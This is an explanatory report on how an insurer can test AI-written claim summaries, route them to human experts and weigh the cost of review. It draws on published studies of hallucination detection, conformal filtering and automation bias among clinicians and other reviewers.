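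Those comparisons need larger samples than people tend to expect. If one group has 3 errors in 150 files and another has 9 in 150, the second group's observed error rate is three times as high (6% against 2%). But the Wilson intervals are 0.7% to 5.7% and 3.2% to 11.0%, so the difference could still be chance. That isn't evidence of equal treatment, though. The insurer should grade more files from both groups and check whether the errors in either group mostly favour the insurer.

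### Running silently beside the staff

A system that passes testing on past files can then go through a silent trial. The system summarises live claims as they arrive, but adjusters don't see the summaries and handle each claim as usual. Experts later grade a sample of the summaries, checking each against the claim file as it stood when the system read it. In the invented caseload, 10% of claims are heading for denial, so one month would supply about 1,000 denials, more than enough for a sample of 300.

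The trial tests for problems that a prepared set of files can hide. Documents may arrive in the wrong order, a policy may have changed last week, or the search tool may fail when the department is busy. Timing also matters, because a trial in July will include few claims for frozen pipes.

Comparing the summaries with the adjusters' notes is an easy way to find claims worth reading, but both can be wrong even when they agree. The sample should therefore include some claims on which the system and the adjuster agreed.

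The system will sometimes be right when the adjuster is wrong. If a summary produced during the silent trial quotes "suddenly" on a claim the adjuster has just refused, the insurer has evidence that it may owe someone $17,400. It should correct that decision even though the trial was not supposed to affect any claims, and it should decide before the trial who will receive such cases. A silent trial can't show whether adjusters will notice the system's mistakes in normal use, because they don't see its summaries during the trial.

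### What three published claims studies measured

"Accuracy" in a claims study can mean that the output resembles past text, that its facts match the documents, or that it leads to the correct decision. An insurer that relies on summaries to decide cover needs evidence that the facts and decisions are correct, but the published studies provide little of it.

| Study | Resemblance to past text or outcomes | Factual accuracy | Correct decisions |
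|---|---|---|---|
| Mo and colleagues | Yes, to the repair the technician recorded | Not tested separately | Not tested |
| Lieberthal and colleagues | No | Partly, through experts' ratings of 20 synthetic claims | Not tested |
| Gartner | Yes, to the outcomes of past appeals | Not tested | Not tested |

Mo and colleagues report 81.5% accuracy for their trained model on 200 claims, with a Wilson interval of about 75% to 86%. People scored how well each suggested repair matched the recorded one, and a score of 0.8 or more counted as accurate, which allowed minor omissions. Accuracy rose to 92.0% on a subset with clear records, but insurers also have to handle claims with unclear records. The study didn't test whether the warranty covered the repair or how much to pay, and the researchers had not yet put the system into use.

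Mo and colleagues' error analysis also shows a risk in using a model to grade output. They had another model score 1,500 test cases on the same scale, then inspected the 81 that scored below 0.8. In 35 of these, the suggestion differed from the record only in wording or in how precisely it named the part. The other 46 omitted a repair, named the wrong action or named the wrong part. The model scored only 5.4% of its cases below 0.8, whereas people had scored 18.5% of the 200 claims below that mark. The two samples may differ, but the gap suggests that the model scored too high, in which case the researchers never inspected many of the errors.

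Lieberthal and colleagues came closest to testing facts, since their reviewers could compare the output with the source documents. They also tested whether the extracted severity ratings improved an estimate of the remaining cost of 420 synthetic claims. The error fell from 6.5% to 4.0%, but they did not test whether the improvement was statistically significant. An estimate of the total can improve while individual ratings remain wrong, because mistakes in opposite directions cancel out. A more accurate total may be good enough for setting reserves, but it doesn't help a policyholder whose claim has the wrong rating.

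Gartner's best model predicted 74% of outcomes correctly. Answering "upheld" every time would have scored 53%, the same as GPT-4o-mini after seeing two examples. The descriptions were a few sentences long and lacked the medical records and insurance contracts needed to check whether a denial was right. They came mostly from people over 50 with commercial plans in two states, and contained too little demographic information to compare groups properly. Gartner had not yet measured agreement between annotators, and advises against treating the predictions as appropriate outcomes or using the data to automate the review of denials.

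## Checking each output and choosing what an expert sees

Testing might show that 5% of an insurer's summaries contain a material error, but not which ones. To find them, the insurer can run automatic checks on every summary and have an expert review the ones that fail. The table lists six checks, roughly from cheapest to most expensive, with examples from the pipe claim.

| Check | Likely to catch | Likely to miss |
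|---|---|---|
| Match dates, amounts and clause numbers against records | A wrong amount, such as $14,800 for the $18,400 estimate | Leakage, which has no field in the records |
| Require a cited passage for each statement | An invented fact that has no source | Leakage, if the summary cites the plumber's note for it |
| Test whether the passage supports the statement | Leakage, because the note doesn't mention it | "The joint had corroded", which is true but incomplete |
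| Compare repeated answers | Leakage that appears in one run in 20 | A wrong inference that appears in every run |
| Have a second model grade the summary | A gradual loss inferred from corrosion | A passage that both models overlook |
| Remove claims with low scores | Invented facts with little support in the file | Any omission, since removal adds nothing |

The missing word "suddenly" is the hardest error for all six checks to catch. Most of them start from a statement in the summary, and an omission leaves no statement to check.

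### Records, citations and support

Matching takes very little computing, because ordinary software can do it without a language model. The software compares each date, amount, name and clause number with the corresponding field in the insurer's records, and it can redo the subtraction that gives $17,400. If it only checks that a date appears somewhere in the file, it will accept the date of the plumber's visit as the date of the loss. The record also has to come from a source other than the model. If the same model misread the estimate when it filled in the record, the wrong figure in its output will match the wrong figure in the record.

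For the citation check, the prompt requires the model to attach a page number and a short quotation to every statement, and software searches the page for the quotation. This exposes most wholly invented facts and clauses, because the model has nothing real to quote. But a statement about leakage could still pass if the model quoted the plumber's words about corrosion as its source. On a poor scan, one misread letter can make a genuine quotation fail.

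A small language model can test whether the passage entails the statement, meaning that anyone who accepts the passage must also accept the statement. The model labels each pair as entailed, contradicted or neither. It should label "the plumber found leakage" as neither and "the loss was gradual" as contradicted, the latter only if the passage it receives includes the word "suddenly". A summary that quotes only the words about corrosion would omit that word, so the software should give the model the whole paragraph around each quotation.

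Small models seem good enough to score which claims to keep. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, compared them with general language models on short biographies that a model had written from Wikipedia pages. A small entailment model matched or beat the general models, and the paper reports that it used over 100 times less computation. The paper's estimates for a single pass show only about 29 times less than gpt-oss-20b, the least demanding general model listed, so the larger figure may depend on running the general model several times.

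### Asking the same question again

Asking a model the same question repeatedly can expose answers that depend on chance. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) turned this idea into a score in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. For a longer text, such as a claim summary, the method works as follows.

1. A model splits the text into factual claims.
2. For each claim, a model writes questions that the claim would answer, such as "What did the plumber find at the joint?"
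3. The original model answers each question three more times.
4. Another model groups the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together only if each entails the other.
5. Software calculates the entropy of the groups, which measures how much the answers vary, and averages it over the questions for that claim.

If p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of answers in each group, counting the original claim as one answer, the entropy is:

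> −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

Suppose the summary reports leakage and the three new answers all leave it out. The two groups then hold 1/4 and 3/4 of the answers, which gives an entropy of 0.56. The entropy would be 0 if all four answers agreed and 1.39 if all four differed. The insurer would flag any claim whose entropy is above a cutoff chosen on graded files. This version only counts answers, so it works with commercial models whose probabilities are undisclosed. The full version weights each group by the probability the model gave the answers in it, and the two versions performed about equally well.

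The two-way test in step 4 is strict. "A corroded joint failed suddenly" entails "a joint had corroded", but not the reverse, so the test puts these answers in separate groups. This strictness can cause false alarms, as when the method separated "1998" from "1 October 1998" in one of the paper's examples. In the pipe claim, it could help by flagging an omission that occurs in some runs but not others.

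On single-sentence answers, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a better score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Three alternative methods scored between 0.69 and 0.70. The models in the experiment are now several generations old. Farquhar and colleagues withheld the source passages because the models made too few mistakes with them, so the result is better evidence about a chatbot answering from memory than about a model reading a claim file.

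Repetition can't expose an error that the model makes every time. If the model treats every corroded joint as a gradual loss, all four answers will agree, the entropy will be zero and the summary will pass. A slightly less consistent error can also pass. One that occurs in 95% of runs would appear in all three new answers about 86% of the time.

*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested how well semantic entropy detects self-consistent errors, where the model's main answer and 15 further samples all have the same wrong meaning. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 on other errors, but only 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent ones, roughly chance or worse. Across nine models from two families, the larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more. If this pattern holds for newer models, repeated sampling will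 find a shrinking share of the errors that remain. For an insurer, ten identical summaries are weak evidence that the summary is right.

### A second model, and a long file

A second model may not repeat the first model's mistake. Tan and colleagues found that when Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same one 9.6% of the time. This figure comes from one pair of models answering short questions. Two models that read the same incomplete file or the same leading prompt would probably share more mistakes.

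In 2026 guidance on classifying critical illness claims, the reinsurer Gen Re recommends having a stronger model grade the output of a cheaper one, and having people review cases where the grader disagrees, is uncertain or finds a contradiction. Gen Re gives no measurements, and the warranty study described earlier suggests caution, because its grading model appeared much more lenient than people. Chen and colleagues got better results from grading models by asking for a numerical score instead of a yes or no, and by averaging several scores. Asking the grader to reason step by step or highlight evidence didn't reliably help, and larger graders weren't reliably better.

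Grading against the whole 62-page claim file also means reading a long document, which would be roughly 40,000 tokens at about 500 words a page. *LongNovel* (2026) tests whether models can tell faithful summaries of novels from faulty ones at four lengths. The scores below are balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faulty summaries a model identifies and the share of sound ones it accepts, so guessing would score 0.5.

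| Checker | 16,000 tokens | 32,000 | 64,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.755 | 0.665 | 0.680 | 0.670 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.785 | 0.770 | 0.810 | 0.740 |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 0.785 | 0.810 | 0.830 | 0.830 |
| Majority vote of these three | 0.820 | 0.815 | 0.830 | 0.820 |
| MiniCheck-7B | 0.500 | 0.392 | 0.420 | 0.310 |

MiniCheck, a small fact-checking model, failed even at the shortest length, so small checkers seem better suited to checking against a cited passage than a whole file. At the two longest lengths, the vote did not significantly improve on DeepSeek-v4-flash alone, although it requires three gradings instead of one. Those lengths had only 100 summaries each, and the 95% interval for DeepSeek's last score runs from 0.75 to 0.90.

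The researchers also tried cutting each summary into pieces and checking each piece against the relevant part of the book. This helped GPT-5.2 slightly, but at 64,000 tokens it lowered the older DeepSeek-v3's score from 0.68 to 0.51. Checking more pieces creates more chances for a false alarm. If a checker wrongly flagged 5% of sound pieces, and its errors were independent, it would flag about 64% of sound summaries cut into 20 pieces. Training on labelled examples looks more promising. It raised Qwen3-8B's score from 0.48 to 0.76 at the longest length, and an insurer that has graded its own summaries could try the same.

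Novels differ greatly from claim files, and the benchmark's eight error types don't include omissions. Some of the models' false alarms came from summaries that had left out peripheral details. A grader trained to accept such gaps might also accept a claim summary that omits the word "suddenly". For a claim summary, it is probably better to ask the grader how the pipe failed according to the file, then compare that answer with the summary.

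### Removing claims until an error rate holds

The checks so far produce warnings without a guaranteed error rate. Conformal methods do offer a guarantee, under certain assumptions. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, showed how to apply these methods to text. An insurer that wanted at least a 90% chance that a summary contained no false claim could proceed like this:

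1. Experts mark every atomic claim in 99 summaries as true or false.
2. A model or formula scores each claim for how likely it is to be true.
3. For each summary, software finds the lowest cutoff at which all the remaining claims are true.
4. It sorts the 99 cutoffs and takes the 90th from the bottom.
5. It deletes every claim in a new summary that scores below this cutoff.

The guarantee depends on exchangeability, meaning that the new summary could equally well have come at any point among the 99. If so, the cutoff it needs is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. For n graded summaries and a tolerated error probability α, the insurer uses the cutoff at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. A 95% target therefore requires at least 19 graded summaries, and with only 19 the insurer has to use the strictest of their cutoffs.

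The 2024 paper *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods* states the result as a limit on the chance that any false claim survives, and notes that it requires exchangeable data. When handling insurance claims, a new model version, a revised form or a season of storms could break this condition. Chen and colleagues tested a similar mismatch by setting the cutoff on factual claims from GPT-4 and applying it to those from another model. Accuracy could then fall below the target, most clearly in mathematics. It also fell sharply when they replaced some true claims with plausible false ones. Adding enough false claims to the graded data brought accuracy back to the target, but the stricter cutoff left many more answers empty.

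The guarantee is also an average, and *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) points out that it may not hold evenly across topics or types of question. If 10% of claims are heading for denial, a method could meet a 90% target overall with 92% on the other claims and only 72% on the denials. And if the experts who graded the original summaries missed errors, the method will treat those errors as acceptable.

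Mohri and Hashimoto reported that filtering could leave most of GPT-4's content in place. On biographies, it raised the share of fully correct answers from 30% to 80%. Filtering removed much more in a more recent study. Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested answers that drew on several rounds of document search, using two small models and 60 questions from each of three datasets. With a 95% target, 96–97% of the filtered responses contained no unsupported claim, compared with 56–76% before filtering. But only 4–31% of the claims survived, and only 10–51% of the responses had any content left.

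Rehman and Yeh count an empty response as fully supported, which makes the 96–97% look better than it is. In every setting, at least 2.8% of all responses contained an unsupported claim. In one setting only 9.7% of responses were non-empty, so an adjuster would have received mostly blank pages, and at least roughly three in ten of the pages with text would have contained an unsupported claim.

Deleting a claim can create a material error. If a summary correctly reported that the joint had corroded but failed suddenly, a filter that removed the second claim would make the summary misleading. This could easily happen with the scoring rule that Rehman and Yeh used, which measures how similar a claim is to the retrieved documents and how similar those documents are to the question. "Failed suddenly" and "failed slowly" might well get similar scores. An insurer would do better to leave the text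 intact and use the cutoff to decide which summaries an expert reads.

### Showing the current policy before approval

An accurate reading of the policy can become wrong if the terms change before the decision. In *EnvOS*, Kadu, Gopal and colleagues (2026) tested a simple remedy, showing the current policy at the moment of approval. The participants were AI agents, not human claims handlers. The researchers fixed the design and analysis before running the experiment.

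Each agent handled ten synthetic insurance claims. It viewed the policy's reimbursement limit, which then changed without notice. The correct payment was either the claimed amount minus the deductible or the new limit, whichever was lower. In one condition the approval screen displayed the current policy, while in the other the agent had to look up the policy again to find the change.

| Agent | Correct without the policy on screen | Correct with it |
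|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0 of 10 | 5 of 10 |

Sonnet's improvement was significant in the planned test (p = 0.008), but not after a correction for all 12 tests in the paper (p = 0.08). Kadu and colleagues chose that correction after they had the claims results. Gemini's improvement was not significant in its own test (p = 0.06). Opus could not improve, because it looked up the policy again in all ten runs without the display, compared with one run for Sonnet.

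Opus was less careful in a second task, booking a clinic appointment whose location had changed. It succeeded in none of 16 runs without help, in 2 with a reminder and a link to the record, and in 15 with the new location on the screen. When given the link, it followed it only once in 16 runs. The improvement over the reminder did remain statistically significant after correction for all 12 tests. The results may have differed between the tasks because the claims instructions referred to the policy in force at approval, while the clinic instructions contained no similar prompt to check.

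This is a reason for an insurer that uses agents to put the relevant passage on the approval screen rather than just link to it. The insurer still has to choose the right passage. The experiment used the limit in force at approval, but property claims normally depend on the policy in force on the date of the loss. For the pipe claim, the screen should show the wording that applied on 14 January, even if the insurer has since changed it.

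### Reviewing 1,350 summaries or all 10,000

Suppose the automatic checks together catch 80% of the faulty summaries in the invented caseload and wrongly flag 10% of the sound ones. This is a balanced accuracy of 0.85, slightly better than the best score on long novels. The checks flag 400 of the 500 faulty summaries and 950 of the 9,500 sound ones, so 1,350 summaries go to experts and the other 100 faulty summaries are not sent.

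| What experts read | Share of errors they correct | Summaries reviewed | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged summaries | 70% | 1,350 | 220 |
| All summaries | 70% | 10,000 | 150 |
| All summaries, with heavier workload | 50% | 10,000 | 250 |

With routing, the experts correct 280 of the 400 errors they see. The 120 they miss and the 100 they never see leave 220 uncorrected. Reviewing everything leaves fewer errors if the experts still catch 70%, but more if the extra work reduces their catch rate to 50%. At a catch rate of 56%, reviewing everything also corrects 280 of the 500 errors. This break-even rate is the share of errors that the checks flag (80%) multiplied by the share of those that the experts correct (70%).

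At ten minutes each, reviewing the flagged summaries would take 225 hours a month and reviewing all of them would take about 1,667. Full review might also correct fewer errors than the comparison assumes, because the errors that the checks miss are probably harder than average for people to find as well. If experts found only 30 of those 100 errors, full review would leave 190 errors, so the insurer would pay for 8,650 extra reviews to correct 30 more. But about seven in ten flags are false alarms, and experts who get used to dismissing them may correct fewer than 70% of the real errors.

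The insurer can change how many summaries the checks flag by moving the cutoff. The middle row of the next table repeats the example, and the other rows are also invented. In every row, experts correct 70% of the errors they see.

| Cutoff | Faulty summaries flagged | Sound summaries flagged | Sent to experts | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong warnings only | 60% | 3% | 585 | 290 |
| Moderate warnings too | 80% | 10% | 1,350 | 220 |
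| Weak warnings too | 95% | 40% | 4,275 | 168 |

Gen Re suggests choosing the cutoff on a set of files with known answers, then adding rules that send certain cases to a person regardless of score. Its examples are cases with unfamiliar medical terms, cases with contradictory facts, and claims unlike those in the existing data. A note that describes both slow corrosion and a sudden failure would be a good candidate for such a rule. Gen Re says no universal standard exists for the share of outputs people should review, and Lieberthal and colleagues leave the appropriate level of human oversight to future work.

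### When a review is worth its cost

Without a standard, the insurer can compare the cost of a review with the loss it is likely to prevent. Suppose a summary has probability p of containing an error that would cause a loss L. Without review, the expected loss is p × L. If reviewers catch a share c of such errors and each review costs k, the expected loss falls to p × (1 − c) × L, but the insurer also pays k. Subtracting one total from the other shows that review pays when:

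> p × c × L > k

If a review costs $10 and catches 70% of errors, checking for a wrongful denial of $17,400 is worth the cost when the probability of that error is above 10/(0.7 × 17,400), which is 0.08%, or about one in 1,200. For a $200 overpayment, the probability must be above 7.1%, or one in 14.

In the example, about 30% of the flagged summaries contain a material error, compared with 1.2% of the unflagged ones. If each error would cause a $200 overpayment, reviewing a flagged summary prevents about $41 of loss on average, which is more than the $10 the review costs. Reviewing an unflagged summary prevents only about $1.60, so it isn't worth the cost. For claims heading for denial, even an unflagged summary is worth reviewing, because the review prevents about $141 of loss on average. If only one in ten of the material errors would cause a wrongful denial, the review still prevents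 about $14.

The insurer should therefore use different cutoffs for different decisions. In the example, 1,000 of the 10,000 claims are due to be denied. If errors and false alarms are spread evenly, the checks leave 865 of those denials unflagged, and 10 of the 865 contain a material error. Reviewing all 865 would cost $8,650 and correct about seven errors, at roughly $1,200 each. That is more than other corrections cost, but far less than a $17,400 loss.

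The same arithmetic applies to the choice of cutoff. Reviewing moderate warnings as well as strong ones costs about $109 for each extra error corrected. Adding weak warnings costs about $557 for each further correction, which would be more than the amount recovered if the errors were $200 overpayments.

Ten dollars probably won't cover the review of a difficult claim. At $60 an hour, it pays for ten minutes, which is enough to check a few cited passages but not to read 62 pages. If a proper review takes an hour, the probability needed to justify it rises to 0.5% for the denial and 43% for the overpayment. On the original assumptions, the unflagged denials would still be worth reviewing, but the flagged overpayments would not.

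The rule also depends on whose losses count. A wrongful denial saves the insurer $17,400 unless the policyholder challenges it, so an insurer that counted only its own losses would spend money looking for overpayments but very little looking for wrongful denials. The loss L therefore has to include the policyholder's losses.

Even then, measuring errors in money leaves out a lot. A $200 error matters far more to someone living on benefits than to an insurer. A later payment may not repair the harm from delayed medical treatment, and a false reason in a denial letter wrongs the person who receives it even if the denial is correct. Errors that fall mostly on one group of claimants are worse than the same number spread evenly. The formula also ignores reviewers who change a correct summary into a wrong one. Some health insurance laws require a person to review a denial regardless of the formula's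 result.

### Sampling the summaries that pass

Under the cost rule, experts don't read most unflagged summaries for low-value payments. The insurer still needs experts to grade a random sample of these. Experts can count false alarms by reading flagged summaries, but they have to read unflagged ones to estimate how many errors the checks miss. If the checks work as assumed, a sample of 300 unflagged summaries would include, on average, three or four with a material error. If a model update cut the share of errors that the checks catch from 80% to 40%, a sample of the same size would include about ten.

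Sampling is also one of the few ways to find errors that the model makes every time, since many of them can pass repeated questioning. The insurer also needs the sample to adjust its cutoffs, because data from flagged summaries alone would overrepresent the errors that the checks already detect.

The experts who grade the sample should work from the original documents where possible. If the scanner skipped the page with the plumber's note, the automatic checks would compare the summary with the same incomplete file, so a summary that listed the cause as unknown could pass all of them.

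## What human reviewers catch and miss

The routing example assumed a catch rate of 70%, meaning that experts correct 70% of the material errors they see. In the closest published experiment on AI-drafted text, the rate was nearer 30%. At that rate, experts who read the 1,350 flagged summaries would correct 120 of the 400 faulty ones, leaving 380 errors in the caseload instead of 220. If they read all 10,000 summaries, 350 errors would still remain.

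Part of the explanation is automation bias, or undue acceptance of a machine's output. An adjuster shows this bias by having the plumber's note open and still taking it to describe leakage, or by never opening the note because the summary seems to cover it. Trusting a machine isn't always a bias, since accepting a summary without checking it is usually a good bet if 95% of summaries are sound.

### Why people accept wrong output

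An adjuster who reads the plumber's note first has to work out what it means, but one who has already read "long-term corrosion and leakage" will tend to look for signs of that in the note. Psychologists call this anchoring. The labelling experiment by Schroeder and colleagues fits this pattern, since people who had seen GPT-4's suggestions gave answers much closer to GPT-4's.

People also search less once they have an answer. *Black Box Warning*, an article about language models in infectious disease medicine, quotes the psychologist Linda Skitka and colleagues, who argued that automated cues make people less likely to seek other information or think hard about what they have. It also describes an electrocardiogram study in which clinicians accepted a computer's wrong diagnosis of an irregular heartbeat in a quarter of cases. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of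 medical education, says that people defer more to outputs that are harder to verify. That is a problem for summaries of long files, because an insurer buys a summariser so that the adjuster needn't read all 62 pages.

Fluent text may make this worse. A tired colleague's muddled report contains warnings, such as a sentence that trails off or an amount that doesn't add up, but a model writes a judgment like "the loss was gradual" as smoothly as it writes the policyholder's address. This is the mechanism people most often blame on generative AI, yet it has the least evidence. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, calls it plausible but reports that none of the studies it found tested it directly.

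Reviewers may also miss more errors when errors are rare. In a 2005 experiment that simulated airport baggage screening, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that people missed about 7% of target objects when half the bags contained one, and about 30% when only one bag in a hundred did. In the invented caseload, a reviewer who approved every summary without reading it would be right 95 times out of 100 and might not hear about the other five for months.

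Time targets make all of this worse, because hurried reviewers first skip the reading that might contradict the summary. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output, argues that when the load exceeds what reviewers can handle, institutions keep approving and still seem to work from the outside. Some reviewers approve in batches, while others judge by signals such as the applicant's reputation. In a claims department, the equivalent would be approving files because they come from a well-known repair firm.

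### Experiments with scores and labels

Most of the older evidence comes from systems that produce a number or a category. In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) asked more than 500 online workers to estimate how likely criminal defendants were to miss their court date or be arrested again before trial. All of the workers read short profiles of the defendants, and some also saw an algorithm's risk score. Those who saw the score made better predictions than those who didn't, but worse predictions than the algorithm alone. They were also poor at judging their own accuracy and the algorithm's.

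The score raised the online workers' estimates more for Black defendants and lowered them more for white ones, so adding a person to the process introduced a disparity that a test of the algorithm alone would have missed. Judges might use the score differently. But the result is a warning for insurers that plan to rely on adjusters to correct unfair output, because adjusters may follow or ignore a summary depending on who the policyholder is.

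The steepest drop in accuracy occurred in radiology. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

| Experience of the radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | When it was wrong |
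|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These radiologists had all the evidence on the screen and didn't need to search a file. They only had to look at the image and disagree, yet even the most experienced got fewer than half of the misleading cases right. It would be a mistake to apply these percentages to claim summaries, because the tasks differ. A radiologist given a category either accepts or rejects it, while an adjuster given eight sentences can accept seven and correct one, and can settle whether a sentence is right by finding a particular word in a particular document.

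### Experiments with generated text

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues, reports a randomised trial of how physicians respond to wrong advice from a language model. Between June and August 2025, 44 physicians in Pakistan each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of AI training, which included evaluating AI output critically. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o or ignore them. For half the physicians, the researchers put deliberate errors in the recommendations for three of the cases.

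The physicians given sound advice averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 8.3 to 19.7. The first group's leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for the second. These averages seem to cover all six cases, although the flawed advice contained errors in only three. If the sound advice worked equally well for both groups, the loss on the three flawed cases would be about twice as large, or roughly 29 points for the leading diagnosis. NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who did was probably larger.

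The trial had no group working without AI, so it can't separate the effect of bad advice from the lack of good advice. A physician who spotted and ignored every planted error would still have had less help than a colleague who received correct advice. Some of the 14-point gap may come from that missing help. It seems unlikely that all of it does, so 20 hours of training probably didn't make the physicians immune to bad advice.

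Checking a draft is closer to claims work than making a diagnosis is. Biro and colleagues (2025) studied how 20 primary care physicians in the Baltimore and Washington area checked AI drafts. According to PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal*, each physician received 18 messages from fictitious patients with AI-drafted replies, 4 of which contained errors. The physicians could edit each reply before "sending" it, and the researchers checked whether the errors were still there.

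According to a summary by epocrates, a medical reference service, 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians dealt inadequately with each error, which is a catch rate of 25–35%. They sent 35–45% of the faulty drafts unedited. Medical Economics reports that all but one of the physicians sent at least one reply with an error. Still, 75% of the physicians considered the drafts safe.

If 7 to 9 physicians sent a given faulty draft untouched, but 13 to 15 failed to correct it properly, between 4 and 8 of them changed the draft and left the error in. They may have softened the tone or added a greeting. An insurer that counted edited summaries as reviewed would be wrongly assuming that adjusters who change a summary have also caught its errors. The estimate of the catch rate is rough because it is based on only 20 physicians and four errors, and physicians answering real patients might take more care.

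A second comparison supports the same conclusion. *One note in three* (2026), a study of AI tools that write medical notes, cites a vendor's preprint in which unaided clinicians found errors in 6.2% of a set of notes and an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4%. If all of the automated findings were real, the clinicians found about a quarter of the faulty notes. But the vendor has an interest in the result, and false alarms from the automated reviewer could also explain the gap.

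In the pipe claim, a reviewer would have to notice that the word "suddenly" is missing. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a paper about legal drafting, argues that reading the output can't reveal an omission even in principle, so the reviewer has to redo the work.

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports that the physicians in Biro's study caught omissions about as often as objective errors, a quarter to a third of each. Experts can notice omissions because they know what a given type of document should contain. A physician can see that a reply lacks a warning about a drug, and an experienced adjuster may notice that a summary of a burst pipe doesn't describe how the pipe burst. But the adjuster can't know what the plumber wrote about it without opening the plumber's note.

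Human reviewers may add most to the automatic checks by catching omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* tested eight ordinary ways of prompting a model to grade medical notes. The best of the scored versions flagged 8.3% of the notes with an omission and 6.5% of the sound ones, little better than flagging at random. Two methods that first listed the facts in the consultation and then looked for each one in the note did better. They caught 25% and 37% of the notes with omissions, with false-alarm rates of 2.7% and 6.2% respectively. The physicians' catch rate was in about the same range, but they had a different task and the researchers call the comparison indicative only.

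Clinicians do seem to filter out some bad drafts. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) used a model to count errors in AI-drafted replies and reports 0.27 errors per draft among those that clinicians chose to use, against a comparison figure of 0.69. This benefit of human review comes from discarding poor drafts rather than repairing them. The researchers had expected clinicians to reject drafts with obvious flaws but miss subtle errors in reasoning, and 27 errors per 100 used drafts is still a lot.

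All of these experiments planted far more errors than the 5% in the invented caseload. Errors appeared in 30% of the mammograms after the first ten, 22% of the patient messages and half of the cases for physicians given flawed advice. If people miss more when errors are rare, reviewers in an ordinary claims department could do worse than the physicians in the experiments. But the participants may have been less careful because their decisions didn't affect real patients, and nobody has measured the net effect in claims work.

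### When people do better with a model

People with AI often outperform people without it. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, which is the usual human-in-the-loop arrangement.

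The study measured differences with Hedges' g, the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual results. People with AI did better than people alone by a g of 0.64. If results follow a bell curve, this puts the average person with AI ahead of about 74% of people without it. People with AI still did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, by a g of 0.23. The size and direction of this difference depended on the task and on whether the person or the AI was better alone.

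| Experiments | Combination compared with the better of the two (g) |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Decisions between fixed options | −0.27 |
| Creating content | +0.19, not statistically significant |
| People better than AI | +0.46 |
| AI better than people | −0.54 |

Two tasks from one of the experiments illustrate the last two rows. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and people who saw the AI's answers 69%. In classifying pictures of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI again 73%, and people who saw the AI's answers 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at recognising when to overrule the machine, but their data can't confirm this.

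The arithmetic behind both results is simple. A reviewer can turn a wrong output into a right one or a right output into a wrong one. If there are E faulty outputs and S sound ones, and reviewers correct a share c of the faulty ones and spoil a share s of the sound ones, then:

> errors after review = E × (1 − c) + S × s

In the hotel task, for every hundred answers, people made four more correct answers wrong than they made wrong answers right. In the bird task, the AI made 27 errors per hundred answers, and people corrected at least 17 of them. In the invented caseload, reviewers who corrected 30% of the 500 faulty summaries would fix 150, but if they also introduced errors into 1.6% of the 9,500 sound ones, they would create about as many new errors. A busy adjuster who changes summaries from memory could easily do that.

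The same researchers have since repeated the analysis for generative AI only. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and extract 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with generative AI did better than people alone by a g of 0.53. In the 171 results that included a measurement of the AI alone, people with AI did worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone, by a g of 0.35. The pattern has therefore held for a newer technology and an almost entirely different set of studies.

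The 2024 analysis found no significant effect from AI explanations, but the update associates them with larger gains over people alone, a difference that matters to insurers. The update also links gains to having people and AI handle different parts of a task. Both findings are exploratory, and the outcomes mix speed, accuracy and creative quality. The researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work themselves, so extraction errors may remain.

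These averages are consistent with the experiments with planted errors. Suppose an adjuster working alone decides 85% of claims correctly, and that this rises to 95% with a sound summary and falls to 40% with a faulty one. If 5% of summaries are faulty, the adjuster decides about 92% of claims correctly overall. But for a policyholder whose summary is faulty, the chance of a correct decision falls from 85% to 40%. With these invented figures, the tool would lower overall accuracy only if more than about 18% of its summaries were faulty.

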